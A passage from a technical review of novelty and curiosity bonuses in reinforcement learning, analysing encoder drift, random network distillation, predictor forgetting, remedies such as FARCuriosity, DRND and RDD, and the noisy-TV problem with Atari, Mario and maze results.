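The ratings are based on how each method works. The researchers did not measure how far any encoder's features moved, so a "No" under "Stable" could describe an encoder that settles early in the run or one that never settles.

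The "Yes" for random features also needs a qualification, because the encoder included batch normalisation in the 3D maze and in the Mario transfer test described below. Batch normalisation rescales each feature by its average and spread over a batch of frames. When the agent reaches a new part of the game, the batches change, and so do the rescaled features of old frames. The features can therefore drift a little even though the random encoder's weights stay fixed.

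Training an encoder beforehand and then freezing it would make learned features stable, but images from later in the game are hard to collect. Without access to the game's internal state, a designer cannot start the game in a late level and record frames there. An agent acting at random mostly produces frames of places near the start. An encoder trained on those frames and then frozen would be stable everywhere, but its features might not be sufficient in the places the agent is supposed to discover.

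Using an encoder trained on unrelated images can avoid this. In *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, Andres and Del Ser (2024) used CLIP, a network trained on images and text, and kept it frozen. Their agents explored small grid worlds for a bonus equal to the distance between the features of consecutive states, divided by the square root of an episodic visit count. When the bonus used the whole map, agents with CLIP features solved four of six tasks in fewer steps than agents with features learned during play, which never solved two of those four. Learned features were faster on the other two tasks, which had a greater variety of objects. They took 2.07 million steps on one, compared with 5.13 million for CLIP, and were only slightly faster on the other. Andres and Del Ser suspect that the frozen features could not adapt to the variety.

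The comparison provides little evidence about drift in a predictor's target, because this bonus has no predictor. The two encoders also received different inputs, with CLIP processing pictures of the grid and the learned encoder processing a compact code for each cell.

### Learning to play without a score

Burda and colleagues trained their agents without extrinsic reward and used the game score only to judge the results. Their 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, Pong with curious agents on both sides, and two versions of a 3D maze, one of them with a TV. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that needs little tuning, usually on 128 copies of the game at once. Most results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

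The encoder turned a stack of four frames into 512 features. The forward model consisted of extra layers on top of the encoder, so part of any drift could cancel out, as in the earlier curiosity module.

The researchers first compared all four feature spaces on eight Atari games and Mario. Pixels did badly everywhere, probably because they were hard for the model to predict and small irrelevant details dominated the error. The variational autoencoder never did better than random or inverse-dynamics features. Its results were also somewhat unstable, so the researchers continued with only random and inverse-dynamics features.

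Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the full set of 48 Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. A caption in the same paper gives these figures as 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored those with random features in 55% of the games.

That last figure, about 26 games out of 48, is close to a tie. If a coin toss decided each game, a given side would win 26 or more about a third of the time. Averages over three runs are also unreliable. In a side experiment that added curiosity to the game's own reward, the mean score on Venture was 416 with a standard error of 416, which is what results when one run scores 1,248 and the other two score zero.

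Game scores are also an imperfect measure of exploration. In Pong, the agent learned to prolong rallies, and its score levelled off. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. Random features can work well when the score and curiosity align. With 2,048 copies of Mario running in parallel, an agent using random features discovered 11 levels.

### When Mario's colours change

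Burda and colleagues found a clearer difference when they moved agents to new levels. They trained agents on level 1-1 of Mario with curiosity alone, continued the training on another level, and compared the result with agents that started there from scratch. Both kinds of features gave a head start on level 1-2, which by their description has the same daytime colours as 1-1. On level 1-3, where they report a change from day to night, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from its earlier training. (In the 2017 study, Pathak and colleagues describe level 2 as the night level and level 3 as looking like level 1, so the two papers disagree about which level changes colour.)

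The researchers tentatively conclude that learned features generalise better to new levels. However, the encoder is used only to compute the reward. The policy is a separate network that takes pixels as input, so the change of colour affects it whichever encoder the agent has. Learned features may have done better because the inverse-dynamics encoder presumably kept training on the new level and adapted to its colours, which random features cannot do. If so, the agent benefited from the same capacity to change that makes the features unstable.

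Alternatively, the inverse-dynamics encoder may have learned on level 1-1 to record Mario's movements and ignore the sky, so its features were useful from the start. Testing a third agent whose inverse-dynamics encoder was frozen after level 1-1 would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Stability or content?

Stability could well be part of the reason random features performed strongly, but the comparison cannot show how much it helped, because no two of the four feature spaces differ only in stability. Random features are stable, but they also contain different information from inverse-dynamics features. Pixels are the most stable and did worst. One of the two unstable feature spaces won slightly more often than random features, so its more useful content made up for any harm from drift.

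Other experiments suggest that content can matter more than stability. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) introduces a method known as E3B, which rewards a state if its features point in a direction that earlier states of the same episode have rarely covered. Its bonus is

φᵀC⁻¹φ, with C = Σφφᵀ + λI,

where φ is the feature vector of the current state, the sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, and λI is a small constant added to the diagonal. On MiniHack, a set of dungeon-exploration tasks, replacing the inverse-dynamics encoder with a fixed random one made the results significantly worse.

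Drift has little effect on E3B. If an encoder update rotates all features by a matrix Q between two episodes, φ becomes Qφ and C becomes QCQᵀ. The rotations cancel, so the bonus stays the same. A random encoder therefore adds little stability here, but loses considerable content. The 2026 paper *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* still trains E3B's features with an inverse-dynamics model.

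Ermolov and Sebe, whose bonus does depend on a predictor, found a similar pattern. When they replaced their learned features with random ones, the agent scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. When they kept the learned features and removed the predictor's memory, it scored 397. The version with learned features also did better on Freeway, Frostbite and Venture, while the version with random features did better on Gravitar and Solaris. These results come from a single seed, and the two versions also differ in their predictors.

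Slowing the encoder's updates tests stability more directly. In *RLeXplore*, a software library with eight kinds of intrinsic reward, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) trained the reward's networks at 100%, 50%, 10% or 1% of opportunities. They used ten seeds on Mario and on a grid world with a locked door. No rate was generally better than the others.

The lag calculation from the start of this report suggests that this result could occur even if drift is harmful. A predictor that closes a fraction α of the gap at each step while its target moves by δ settles at a gap of δ/α. Updating both networks a tenth as often divides both δ and α per step by ten, so the gap stays the same. Slowing only the encoder while training the predictor at full speed would have tested drift better. Even then, an encoder that trains only 1% of the time learns less, so what its features encode would differ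 too.

One result in the 2017 study hints that drift was mild, at least in that case. Pathak and colleagues took an agent trained on the first level of Mario and continued training it on the third, where it met an obstacle it could not pass. Its average distance fell from 319 without further training to 97 after 1.5 million more iterations. They explain that the agent already knew the stretch before the obstacle, received almost no curiosity reward there and gradually lost its skills. If they are right, the reward for familiar places came close to zero while the encoder was still learning, which strong, lasting drift would have prevented. However, they do not plot the reward, so their explanation is untested.

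### The reward moves even when the features do not

The reward would change during training even with a frozen encoder, because a novelty bonus is meant to fade. Most remedies limit how much this change affects training. Burda and colleagues rescale the reward, and Yuan and colleagues found that without some rescaling, agents failed to explore with almost all of the eight intrinsic rewards they tested. Yuan and colleagues also got better results in randomly generated mazes by estimating future intrinsic and extrinsic reward separately, which keeps the changing bonus out of the estimate of task reward.

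In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) train two policies, one to explore and one to do the task. Their method, DeRL, was less sensitive than single-policy training to the size of the exploration bonus and how fast it fades. The exploring policy still has to learn from a reward that changes during training.

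Creus Castanyer and colleagues address the changing reward with a method called Stationary Objectives for Exploration (SOFE), which adds the visit counts, or whatever else determines the bonus, to the agent's input. The bonus is then a fixed function of what the agent observes. Each new value of the added quantities must also follow from the old value and the latest step. Counts meet this condition because each step adds one to a single entry.

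In a maze whose goal takes at least 75 actions to reach, PPO and A2C, another common algorithm, performed near-optimally only with SOFE. SOFE also helped policies with a memory, even though they could in principle have kept count themselves. When the researchers gave trained agents a made-up table in which every cell except one had been visited, the agents headed for that cell, which shows that the policies use the counts.

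SOFE's results against DeRL are more mixed. On DeepSea, a grid task that gets harder with size, SOFE with the DQN algorithm scored 0.42 at the largest size, compared with 0.10 for DeRL. With A2C, DeRL did better at four of the five sizes.

SOFE is hard to apply to a bonus whose features drift. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not apply it to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The module's encoder and forward model have about 178,000 weights, based on the layer sizes given for the VizDoom agent, compared with 1,024 counts for a 32-by-32 maze. The weights also don't meet the condition on regular change, because they depend on whole batches of experience, not just the latest step.

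When applied to E3B, SOFE gives the policy the matrix C or its diagonal. In randomly generated mazes, E3B reached the goal consistently only with this addition. The paper treats C as the only part of the bonus that changes. This is true within an episode if the encoder stays fixed, but over a whole run the encoder changes too. SOFE can therefore make the policy sensitive to encoder changes that don't affect the bonus. For example, rotating the features by Q leaves E3B's bonus the same but turns C into QCQᵀ, so the policy receives different numbers for the same history of visits and has to relearn how to read them. A table of counts avoids this problem because each entry always refers to the same place.

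Giving the policy every weight would not help either, because SOFE makes a reward easier to predict without changing its value. If an encoder update raised the bonus for a corridor the agent had crossed ten thousand times, a policy with full information would learn to predict the false novelty and return to the corridor sooner.

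## Random network distillation: a fixed target and a predictor that forgets

In the 2018 curiosity study, the predictor estimated the features of the next observation from the current one and the action. In a separate paper from the same year, Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation (RND), which gives the predictor the simpler task of reproducing the features of the observation it receives. Those features come from a random network that is never trained, which removes the representation drift that encoder updates cause. The bonus for an old state can still rise, because the predictor forgets and because the inputs to the frozen network shift during training.

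### How the bonus works

RND has two networks. The target network φ starts with random weights and keeps them for the whole run. The predictor f starts with different random weights, receives the same observation and learns to output the same features. When the agent reaches an observation x′, the bonus is

‖f(x′) − φ(x′)‖².

After each batch of play, gradient descent adjusts the predictor to reduce its error on that batch's observations, so the bonus should shrink where the agent has been.

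The predictor doesn't receive the previous observation or the action. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that in an environment with simple physics, a model that has learned the rules can predict a state the agent has never visited, so a curiosity bonus would give no reward for going there. RND's predictor has no such rules to learn, so it can only predict accurately on observations like those it has trained on.

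Burda and colleagues used a small experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to check whether the error tracks familiarity. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros, which stood for states seen many times, and one other digit, which stood for rare states. They varied the share of the other digit while keeping the total number of images the same, then measured the error on new images of that digit. The error was smaller when the training data contained more examples of the digit.

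A powerful enough training algorithm might turn the predictor into an exact copy of the target network, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never seen. In the MNIST experiment, ordinary gradient descent did not generalise that far. However, the predictor trained on both digits together, whereas an agent may see one part of a game early on and then spend millions of frames elsewhere. The experiment can't show how well the predictor works under those conditions.

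"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first is useful for exploration. RND avoids the second and third because the target is a fixed function of the observation and the predictor can be built to represent it. In the notation used earlier for an encoder update, Δ is zero. The fourth cause remains, and it includes predictor forgetting.

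As in the curiosity study, a stable target was not enough by itself. The researchers also tested an agent identical to RND except that its bonus was an autoencoder's error in rebuilding the image. The image is just as stable a target, but this agent did worse than RND and better than an agent with no bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND reached an average score of 8,152 after about two billion frames, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The researchers reported that no earlier method had beaten that human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

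### Running normalisation shifts the inputs

A frozen network cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs. If pixel values vary little, its output may hardly differ from one observation to the next. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract each pixel's running mean, divide by its running standard deviation, and clip the result to the range −5 to 5. They estimate the initial means and standard deviations from a short period of random play, and the algorithm updates them after every batch. Both the target network and the predictor receive the normalised image.

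The target network's weights are fixed, but its features for an old screen still change when the normalisation statistics change, because the network then receives a different normalised image. Batch normalisation had the same effect in the 2018 curiosity study.

Suppose a pixel is black (0) in a game's first room and white (1) in the second. When 1% of all frames so far come from the second room, the pixel's mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalisation turns black into about −0.1 and white into about 10, which the program clips to 5. Once half of all frames come from the second room, black becomes −1 and white becomes 1. The first room has not changed, but for every such pixel in it, the frozen network now receives a value about ten times as far from zero.

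Part of this change may cancel out because the predictor receives the same normalised image as the target. The inputs also gradually settle if the statistics average over the whole run, because the hundredth batch has a weight of 1% when it arrives and the ten-thousandth a weight of 0.01%. With a moving average that gives recent data a constant weight, the inputs could keep shifting for as long as the agent finds new places.

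*NASDAQ* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general rather than novelty bonuses, argues for the moving average on the grounds that statistics over the whole history do not account for shifts in what the agent observes. Adapting faster may well help a network that is still learning, but with a frozen target network it would also make the prediction target change faster.

Neither Burda and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues measured how far normalisation moves the target's output. Yuan and colleagues did measure how it affects the agent's results, in the same RLeXplore experiments that varied how often the reward's networks train. They compared running normalisation with a fixed scaling that divides every pixel by 255. With the fixed scaling, the RND agent scored zero on Mario, so the lack of per-pixel normalisation was far worse there than any harm from the shifting inputs.

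Yuan and colleagues give the same explanation as Burda and colleagues, that a random network's features carry very little information without normalisation. That can't be the whole explanation, because another bonus in their library, RE3, also uses a frozen random network, and it did best on Mario with division by 255. The comparison also leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to compute each pixel's mean and standard deviation during the initial random play and then freeze them. The target would then be truly fixed. But a pixel that never changed during random play would have a standard deviation near zero, so even a slight change later would push its normalised value to the limit of 5.

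RND's target network is not trained, so the experiment on training frequency tests only the predictor. RND worked best when the predictor was trained on all samples in Mario and on half of them in the locked-door grid world. In both environments, it also worked best without rescaling the reward, although almost all the other bonuses needed rescaling. This fits the earlier concern that dividing by a shrinking spread enlarges leftover errors, but other explanations are possible.

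When Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of the game instead of 32, they discarded three quarters of the predictor's training data to slow its learning, so that the bonus would not fade before the policy had learned from it. A slower predictor makes the bonus for new states last longer, but it also takes longer to relearn a state whose bonus has come back.

### The first frame of Jamesbond

Predictor forgetting is an example of catastrophic forgetting, a common problem in neural networks. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, looked for it in RND's predictor using Jamesbond, an Atari game in which the player can move in only one direction. Every episode starts with the same frame, so the agent sees that frame more often than almost anything else in the game. The bonus for that frame should fall quickly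 towards zero, but it rose throughout training.

The researchers attribute this to the agent surviving longer as it improves. Early in training, the agent dies quickly, so the predictor gets only a few updates before the agent returns to the first frame. Later, episodes are longer, and the predictor trains on many other frames in between. The plot shows the bonus relative to its average over training, so it shows the trend but not how large the false bonus was compared with the bonus for a new place.

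They then reproduced the effect in a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell has its own observation, a fixed list of 32 random numbers. The agent starts in the centre and wanders at random for a million steps in total, without being allowed to step back onto the starting cell. The predictor trains on one observation at a time. Hwang and colleagues tracked the prediction error for the starting cell under three conditions:

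- With no resets, the predictor trained on the starting cell only once, at the beginning, and the error rose.
- With a reset every 200 steps, the error kept falling.
- With episodes that grew longer, lasting 10 steps at first and 10 more each time, the error rose despite the resets.

In the last condition, a million steps contain about 446 episodes, compared with 5,000 when every episode lasts 200 steps. Its final episodes last almost 4,500 steps. The starting cell therefore gets fewer visits, with longer gaps between them. Even so, a count bonus would have fallen with each visit.

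The grid rules out other explanations that are possible in Jamesbond. The target is frozen and the observations contain no noise. The agent wanders over the same cells throughout, so running statistics would probably shift little. In Jamesbond, the agent eventually reaches new scenery, which could change the normalised version of the first frame. However, the grid probably exaggerates the speed of forgetting, because the predictor trains on one observation at a time rather than on batches from many parallel games, where some games are usually near the start while others are far ahead.

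Hwang and colleagues ran a further test on Jamesbond using stored frames, the kind of check that could have revealed drift in Stadie and colleagues' autoencoder. They recorded an episode with the agent after 20 million frames of training, then computed the bonus for the same moments with the predictor from 20, 60 and 100 million frames. The bonus was lower at 60 million frames than at 20 million at every moment they examined. At 100 million, it had risen again. They suggest that the agent had begun to reach the ocean more often, where the background and enemies are different, and that training on those frames displaced what the predictor had learned about the earlier scene.

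They chose the moments just before the agent died, when a high bonus encourages it to repeat a fatal mistake. Burda and colleagues had seen RND agents seek out danger in Montezuma's Revenge. Once the agents had all the rewards they could reliably collect, they kept jumping over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. The researchers thought this might happen because dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Forgetting could add to the effect, since the predictor is seldom trained on rare situations, but nobody tested this in Montezuma's Revenge.

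### How much forgetting does harm

A rising bonus at one frame does not show that the agent explores any worse. To measure the harm, Hwang and colleagues replaced the predictor with a table of counts and made the table forget at a controlled rate. The bonus for an observation is 1/√N. At every iteration, the program updates each count by

N ← γN + b,

where b is 1 if the agent has just seen that observation and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, this is an ordinary visit count. With a smaller γ, old visits gradually lose their weight.

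The task, MultiRoom-N6, is a small grid world with six rooms in a row. The agent has to open the doors and reach a goal in the last room within 120 steps. The only extrinsic reward is 1 − 0.9t/120 for reaching the goal after t steps. Each setting had three runs of 10 million steps. An agent without a bonus learned nothing. With ordinary counts, the average return reached 0.6, equivalent to reaching the goal every time in about 53 steps. The return was lower with γ = 0.9995 and almost zero with γ = 0.999.

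These factors compound over iterations. After 5,000 iterations without a visit, γ = 0.999 reduces a count to 0.7% of its former value, which multiplies the bonus by about 12. With γ = 0.9995, the bonus grows about 3.5 times. Even if the agent sees an observation at every iteration, its count can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so its bonus never falls below about 0.03.

How severe this forgetting is depends on the length of an iteration, which Hwang and colleagues do not define. If an iteration is one time step, 5,000 iterations correspond to about 42 full-length episodes, and the agent could easily fail to enter a distant room for that long. If it is one round of training with the batch size from their Atari experiments, the whole run has only about 2,400 iterations, so the bonus for a state that the agent abandoned at the start would grow by a factor of 3.4 at most. The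 second reading would make the result more striking, because a much smaller increase in old bonuses would have been enough to ruin the agent's performance.

The experiment doesn't change how the agent represents a state, so it measures the harm of false novelty but not of encoder drift. Steady decay increases every unvisited state's bonus by the same factor, and the places the agent has neglected longest gain the most. But encoder drift can be uneven, and it can affect a room the agent has only just left. Which is more harmful probably depends on the layout of the task. In a row of rooms with the goal at the far end, any extra bonus for the early rooms draws the agent away from the goal.

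### Separate predictors or a replay memory

Hwang and colleagues' remedy, FARCuriosity, gives different parts of the game their own predictors. The agent starts with one. The program treats a bonus more than ten times its recent average as a sign that the agent has entered a different kind of place. It then saves the current predictor, along with the observation that triggered the switch, and starts a new one. A saved predictor doesn't train, so it can't forget. When the agent later meets an observation that closely matches a saved one, the program restores the predictor saved with it.

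The program compares observations using features from RND's frozen network, which all predictors share, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for a match. If the encoder drifted, a stored feature vector might no longer match the same place, so the program would have to store the raw observation and encode it again at each comparison.

The researchers tested FARCuriosity on 16 Atari games, with three runs of 100 million frames each. In Jamesbond, the bonus for the first frame rose briefly, then stayed roughly level after about 30 million steps. The table shows scores for eight of the games. Variety is their measure of how much the screen changes, calculated as the average standard deviation of a pixel over frames from a trained agent's play.

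| Game | Variety | No bonus | RND | FARCuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 30.4 | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| Jamesbond | 30.4 | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
| Wizard of Wor | 14.2 | 7,392 | 6,123 | 5,782 |
| Frostbite | 10.5 | 1,445 | 2,282 | 9,392 |
| Freeway | 7.2 | 29.0 | 21.3 | 25.1 |
| Seaquest | 5.6 | 937 | 962 | 2,219 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4.2 | 0 | 210 | 0 |
| Tennis | 1.6 | 7.8 | −5.1 | −8.0 |

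FARCuriosity beat RND in eight of the 16 games, mostly those with a varied screen, where forgetting should be worst. In Freeway, FARCuriosity never started a second predictor, so both agents used the same method, yet they scored 21.3 and 25.1. The gains in Jamesbond and Frostbite are far too large to be explained by chance differences of that size.

It is less clear that remembering old places produced the gains. RND scored about the same in Jamesbond as the agent with no bonus, so forgetting did not lower its score below that level. Besides preventing forgetting, FARCuriosity starts each new predictor untrained, which gives the agent a large bonus for everything it sees, including places the previous predictor had already been trained on. In a game that only moves forward, getting new rewards each time the scenery changes may itself encourage the agent to keep going. Testing an agent that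 started new predictors but never recalled the old ones would have separated the two effects.

The same mechanism can do harm by creating predictors that aren't needed. In Tennis, where the background never changes, the program created about 600. In Wizard of Wor it reached its limit of 800, after which each new predictor replaced the one unused for longest, and what the old one had learned was lost. The researchers suspect that unnecessary splitting also caused the failure on Montezuma's Revenge, which they class as one of the least varied games. That rating reflects how few rooms their reference agent reached; the first level alone has 24. Training was also only a twentieth as long as in Burda and colleagues' experiments, and RND itself had barely begun to score.

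Lee and Kim (2019) proposed a simpler remedy in *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution*. While training a simulated combat drone to avoid missiles, they described forgetting in RND's predictor four years before Hwang and colleagues. They store the predictor's past inputs together with the target network's outputs and train the predictor on random samples from this memory, so it is still trained on places the agent has left.

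The test used a two-dimensional grid with no extrinsic reward. Without the replay memory, maps of the predictor's error showed it rising again in areas the agent had explored earlier. With the memory, the error in those areas stayed relatively low, and the average exploration score over 30 runs rose from 43.2 to 46.7. That gain is hard to interpret because the published formula multiplies the average explored share of the four quadrants by a quantity σ and by 100. If σ is the standard deviation across quadrants, the score could never exceed 37.5, which is below both reported scores. The error maps are better evidence that the memory reduces forgetting.

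The remedy suits RND because the target network is frozen, so its stored outputs stay correct. If the encoder were still training, the stored outputs would go out of date and the predictor would train on old targets. Normalisation with running statistics causes a milder version of this problem, but storing raw frames and recomputing the features could avoid it.

Lee and Kim acknowledge that storage is limited. Their predictor received only the drone's coordinates, encoded as 33 numbers, whereas an Atari frame at the usual resolution of 84 by 84 takes about 7 kilobytes. A million frames would fill 7 gigabytes but include only 0.2% of the roughly 490 million observations in one of Burda and colleagues' standard runs. A random sample of that size might be enough if most frames resemble one another, but it would contain few frames from rarely visited places.

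### Unequal bonuses after equal visits

A familiar state can also keep a comparatively high bonus without any forgetting. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which RND's bonus fails to match visit counts. Before training, states the agent has never seen receive unequal bonuses. After long training, the bonus no longer reflects how often the agent has visited each state, so it can't distinguish fairly familiar states from very familiar ones.

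Linear networks illustrate the first problem. If both networks are linear and their weights are drawn independently from a distribution with variance σ², the expected starting bonus for an input x is 2σ²‖x‖². An image whose pixel vector has twice the norm of another's therefore has four times the expected starting bonus, although both images are equally new.

Yang and colleagues' method, DRND, uses N frozen random networks instead of one. Part of the bonus is the predictor's squared distance from the average of their outputs. In the linear case, averaging lowers the expected starting bonus to (1 + 1/N)σ²‖x‖². The difference between two states' bonuses shrinks by up to half, but a state with twice the norm still gets four times the bonus. In their tests with real networks, the improvement was larger than this suggests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting bonuses and a uniform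 distribution, which is zero when the two are identical, was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for DRND.

DRND makes the target random so that visit counts can be recovered. Each time the agent visits a state, the program randomly picks one of the N frozen networks and trains the predictor on its output. No single prediction can match all of the networks, so after n visits the predictor's best output is the average of the n targets it has received. The expected squared distance between that average and the mean μ of all N networks is v/n, where v is the variance of the networks' outputs, so the average usually lies closer to μ after more visits. The predictor's output can therefore be used to estimate 1/n without a separate table of counts.

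For each output, Yang and colleagues compute this estimate as (f² − μ²)/v and add its square root, weighted by a constant, to the first part of the bonus. The estimate equals 1/n on average, but it can be negative when f happens to be smaller than μ. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (RDD; Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses (f − μ)²/v instead, which is never negative and varies less. RDD also replaces the set of frozen networks with a single one and adds random noise of known variance to its output before each training step. The noise doesn't attract the agent, because the bonus measures the distance to the noise-free output rather than to the noisy training target.

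Fang and colleagues compared the methods on a set of 100 observations. After n visits to each observation, RND's bonuses varied clearly between observations, whereas RDD's stayed close to 1/n. With an ideal predictor and 512 outputs, the random error in RDD's estimate would be only about 6%. In full training runs on Montezuma's Revenge, RDD scored 8,239, DRND 6,829 and RND 5,494. The advantage over RND may partly reflect the training setup, since Burda and colleagues' original RND agent scored 8,152 in 2018. On Gravitar, DRND did better than RDD, scoring 3,875 against 3,342.

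Both methods rely on a predictor that gives every past visit equal weight, but a network in training does not. Suppose the predictor moves a tenth of the way towards each new target. Recent targets then count for more than old ones, and the squared distance from μ settles at about v/19. After a million visits to a state, the bonus would be about the same as an equal-weight predictor would give after 19.

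Training on other states can also make the predictor forget what it learned. Fang and colleagues show that RDD's bonus is at most v/n plus the expected squared distance between the current predictor and the ideal one. More visits shrink the first term, but forgetting increases the second, so the bound doesn't rule out the kind of rise that Hwang and colleagues saw in Jamesbond. The tests on small data sets would not reveal this forgetting, because they retrain the predictor on every observation at short intervals.

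## The noisy TV, and how to tell randomness from drift

Freezing the encoder prevents the representation drift that training causes, but the agent can still be drawn to randomness in the environment. Such an agent looks much like one that keeps returning to a familiar room because the encoder now represents it differently. Two experiments from 2018 show the effect of randomness when the features are frozen.

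### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues had not seen randomness trap their curious agents in games, so they designed an environment where it would. They began with a nine-room 3D maze built in the Unity game engine. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It receives an extrinsic reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, agents with random or inverse-dynamics features typically learned to reach it every time.

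The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although with enough training the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently in some runs.

The next channel is unpredictable, so a predictor minimizes its expected error by outputting the average of the channels' features. If K channels are equally likely and their feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, this average has a squared length of 1/K. The lowest possible expected bonus is then 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two channels and 0.9 for ten. With an untrained predictor, the bonus would start at about 2, so training roughly halves the ten-channel bonus and then stops reducing it. But the bonus for an ordinary corridor falls towards zero, so the TV becomes relatively more attractive the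 longer the agent explores.

The slowdown with random features shows that a noisy TV can hurt learning even when the encoder isn't trained. Batch normalisation could still shift those features slightly, but the agents without a TV had the same normalisation and learned well.

The slowdown with inverse-dynamics features is compatible with the earlier result from Pathak and colleagues, whose agent coped with white noise over 40% of its view, because that noise didn't depend on the agent's actions. In the maze the agent controls the TV, and the encoder can identify the channel-changing action from its effect on the screen, so training favours features that represent the TV. Those features could in principle record only that the picture changed, but the training objective doesn't make the encoder discard which picture appeared.

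### The same frozen target with a different prediction task

Burda and colleagues made a closer comparison by changing their RND agent's prediction task and keeping the rest of the method, including the reward scaling, the same. The original predictor copies the random features of the observation it receives, while the new one had to guess those of the next observation from the current observation and the action. The researchers expected similar results from the two agents except where the new agent could exploit randomness.

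| Game | No bonus | RND | Forward-dynamics error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-dynamics agent did far worse than an agent with no bonus. By the end of training it was moving back and forth between two rooms. The cause was the "sticky actions" that the researchers used to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. With probability 0.25, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent near the edge of a room can't predict whether one more step will take it across.

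If the agent crosses with probability p, and the two possible next screens have features a distance D apart, the best prediction has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)D². D is presumably small in the middle of a room, where a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, and larger at the edge, where the whole screen changes. With p = 0.25 and two feature vectors of length 1 at right angles, the bonus would stay at 0.375 forever. RND's predictor receives whichever screen appeared, and both are familiar, so its error should be low.

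Drift in the target network's weights cannot explain the gap, because those weights were frozen for both agents. The running normalisation of the images could have moved the targets a little, but it would change little while an agent kept seeing the same two rooms. Predictor forgetting is also an unlikely cause, since the predictor was constantly training on those rooms. The exact size of the gap is less certain, because the text describes a comparison with the same non-recurrent policy, whereas the summary scores accompany plots of recurrent policies.

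### Where a moving encoder enters the list of errors

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues attribute prediction error to too little similar training data, randomness, a model that can't fit the target, and learning dynamics. They write that all four contribute at once in practice. Their definitions assume a single target function that stays the same throughout training.

The error caused by a moving encoder could fit any of the four categories. The predictor has been trained on few examples of the current target, even if it has been trained on the observation many times. If we pool all the training data, the same observation appears with many different targets, which looks like randomness. The predictor also lacks a necessary input, the encoder's current weights. And the optimiser has not yet found the best predictor for the latest features. All four explanations are correct, but the remedies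 they suggest may not help. For instance, more examples collected under an old encoder would only train the predictor on outdated targets.

It is clearer to write the drift out as its own term. Let φₜ and fₜ be the encoder and predictor at time t, and let μₜ be the average of φₜ(x′) over all the observations that could follow x and a. The expected bonus is

E‖fₜ − φₜ(x′)‖² = E‖φₜ(x′) − μₜ‖² + ‖fₜ − μₜ‖².

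The first term on the right is the noisy TV's contribution, which remains even when the predictor is perfect. The second is the squared gap between the prediction and the best possible one. If the agent last visited the state at time s, that gap is

fₜ − μₜ = (fₛ − μₛ) + (fₜ − fₛ) − (μₜ − μₛ).

The first bracket is what the predictor had not yet learned at the last visit. The second is the change in its prediction since then, and the third is the drift of the target. If the predictor takes raw observations, the second bracket is the effect of training on other states, including forgetting. If it takes encoded observations, its prediction also changes when the encoder changes, and part of the second bracket may cancel the third.

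Training the encoder can also change the noise term. As the encoder learns to tell the TV's channels apart, their features spread out and the bonus for watching grows. If it learns to ignore the screen, the bonus shrinks. Freezing the encoder early could therefore prevent drift but preserve a large bonus for noise.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) proposes rewarding only the part of an outcome that the agent could have learned to predict. Its example is a bet on a hidden dice roll. A player who knows the rules, bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number, which fully explains the loss. A player who doesn't know the rules can't make that inference or use it, and still has something to learn from another bet.

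In their method, one network looks at the whole transition and produces a hindsight vector z, which is supposed to contain the luck involved. A second network, g, then rebuilds the outcome from the state, the action and z. The intrinsic reward is the average of

(1/λ)‖g(x,a,z) − φ(x′)‖² + log [p(z | x,a) / p(z)],

where λ is a constant. The first term is the error in rebuilding the outcome. Without the second term, z could simply be a copy of the outcome, and every reward would vanish, including the rewards for real novelty. The second term penalises z for containing anything that depends on the state or the action. In practice the method estimates this term with a third network, which learns to tell a transition's own z from those of other transitions. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward goes to zero at the optimum, even in a random environment, provided that the networks can represent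 the true solution.

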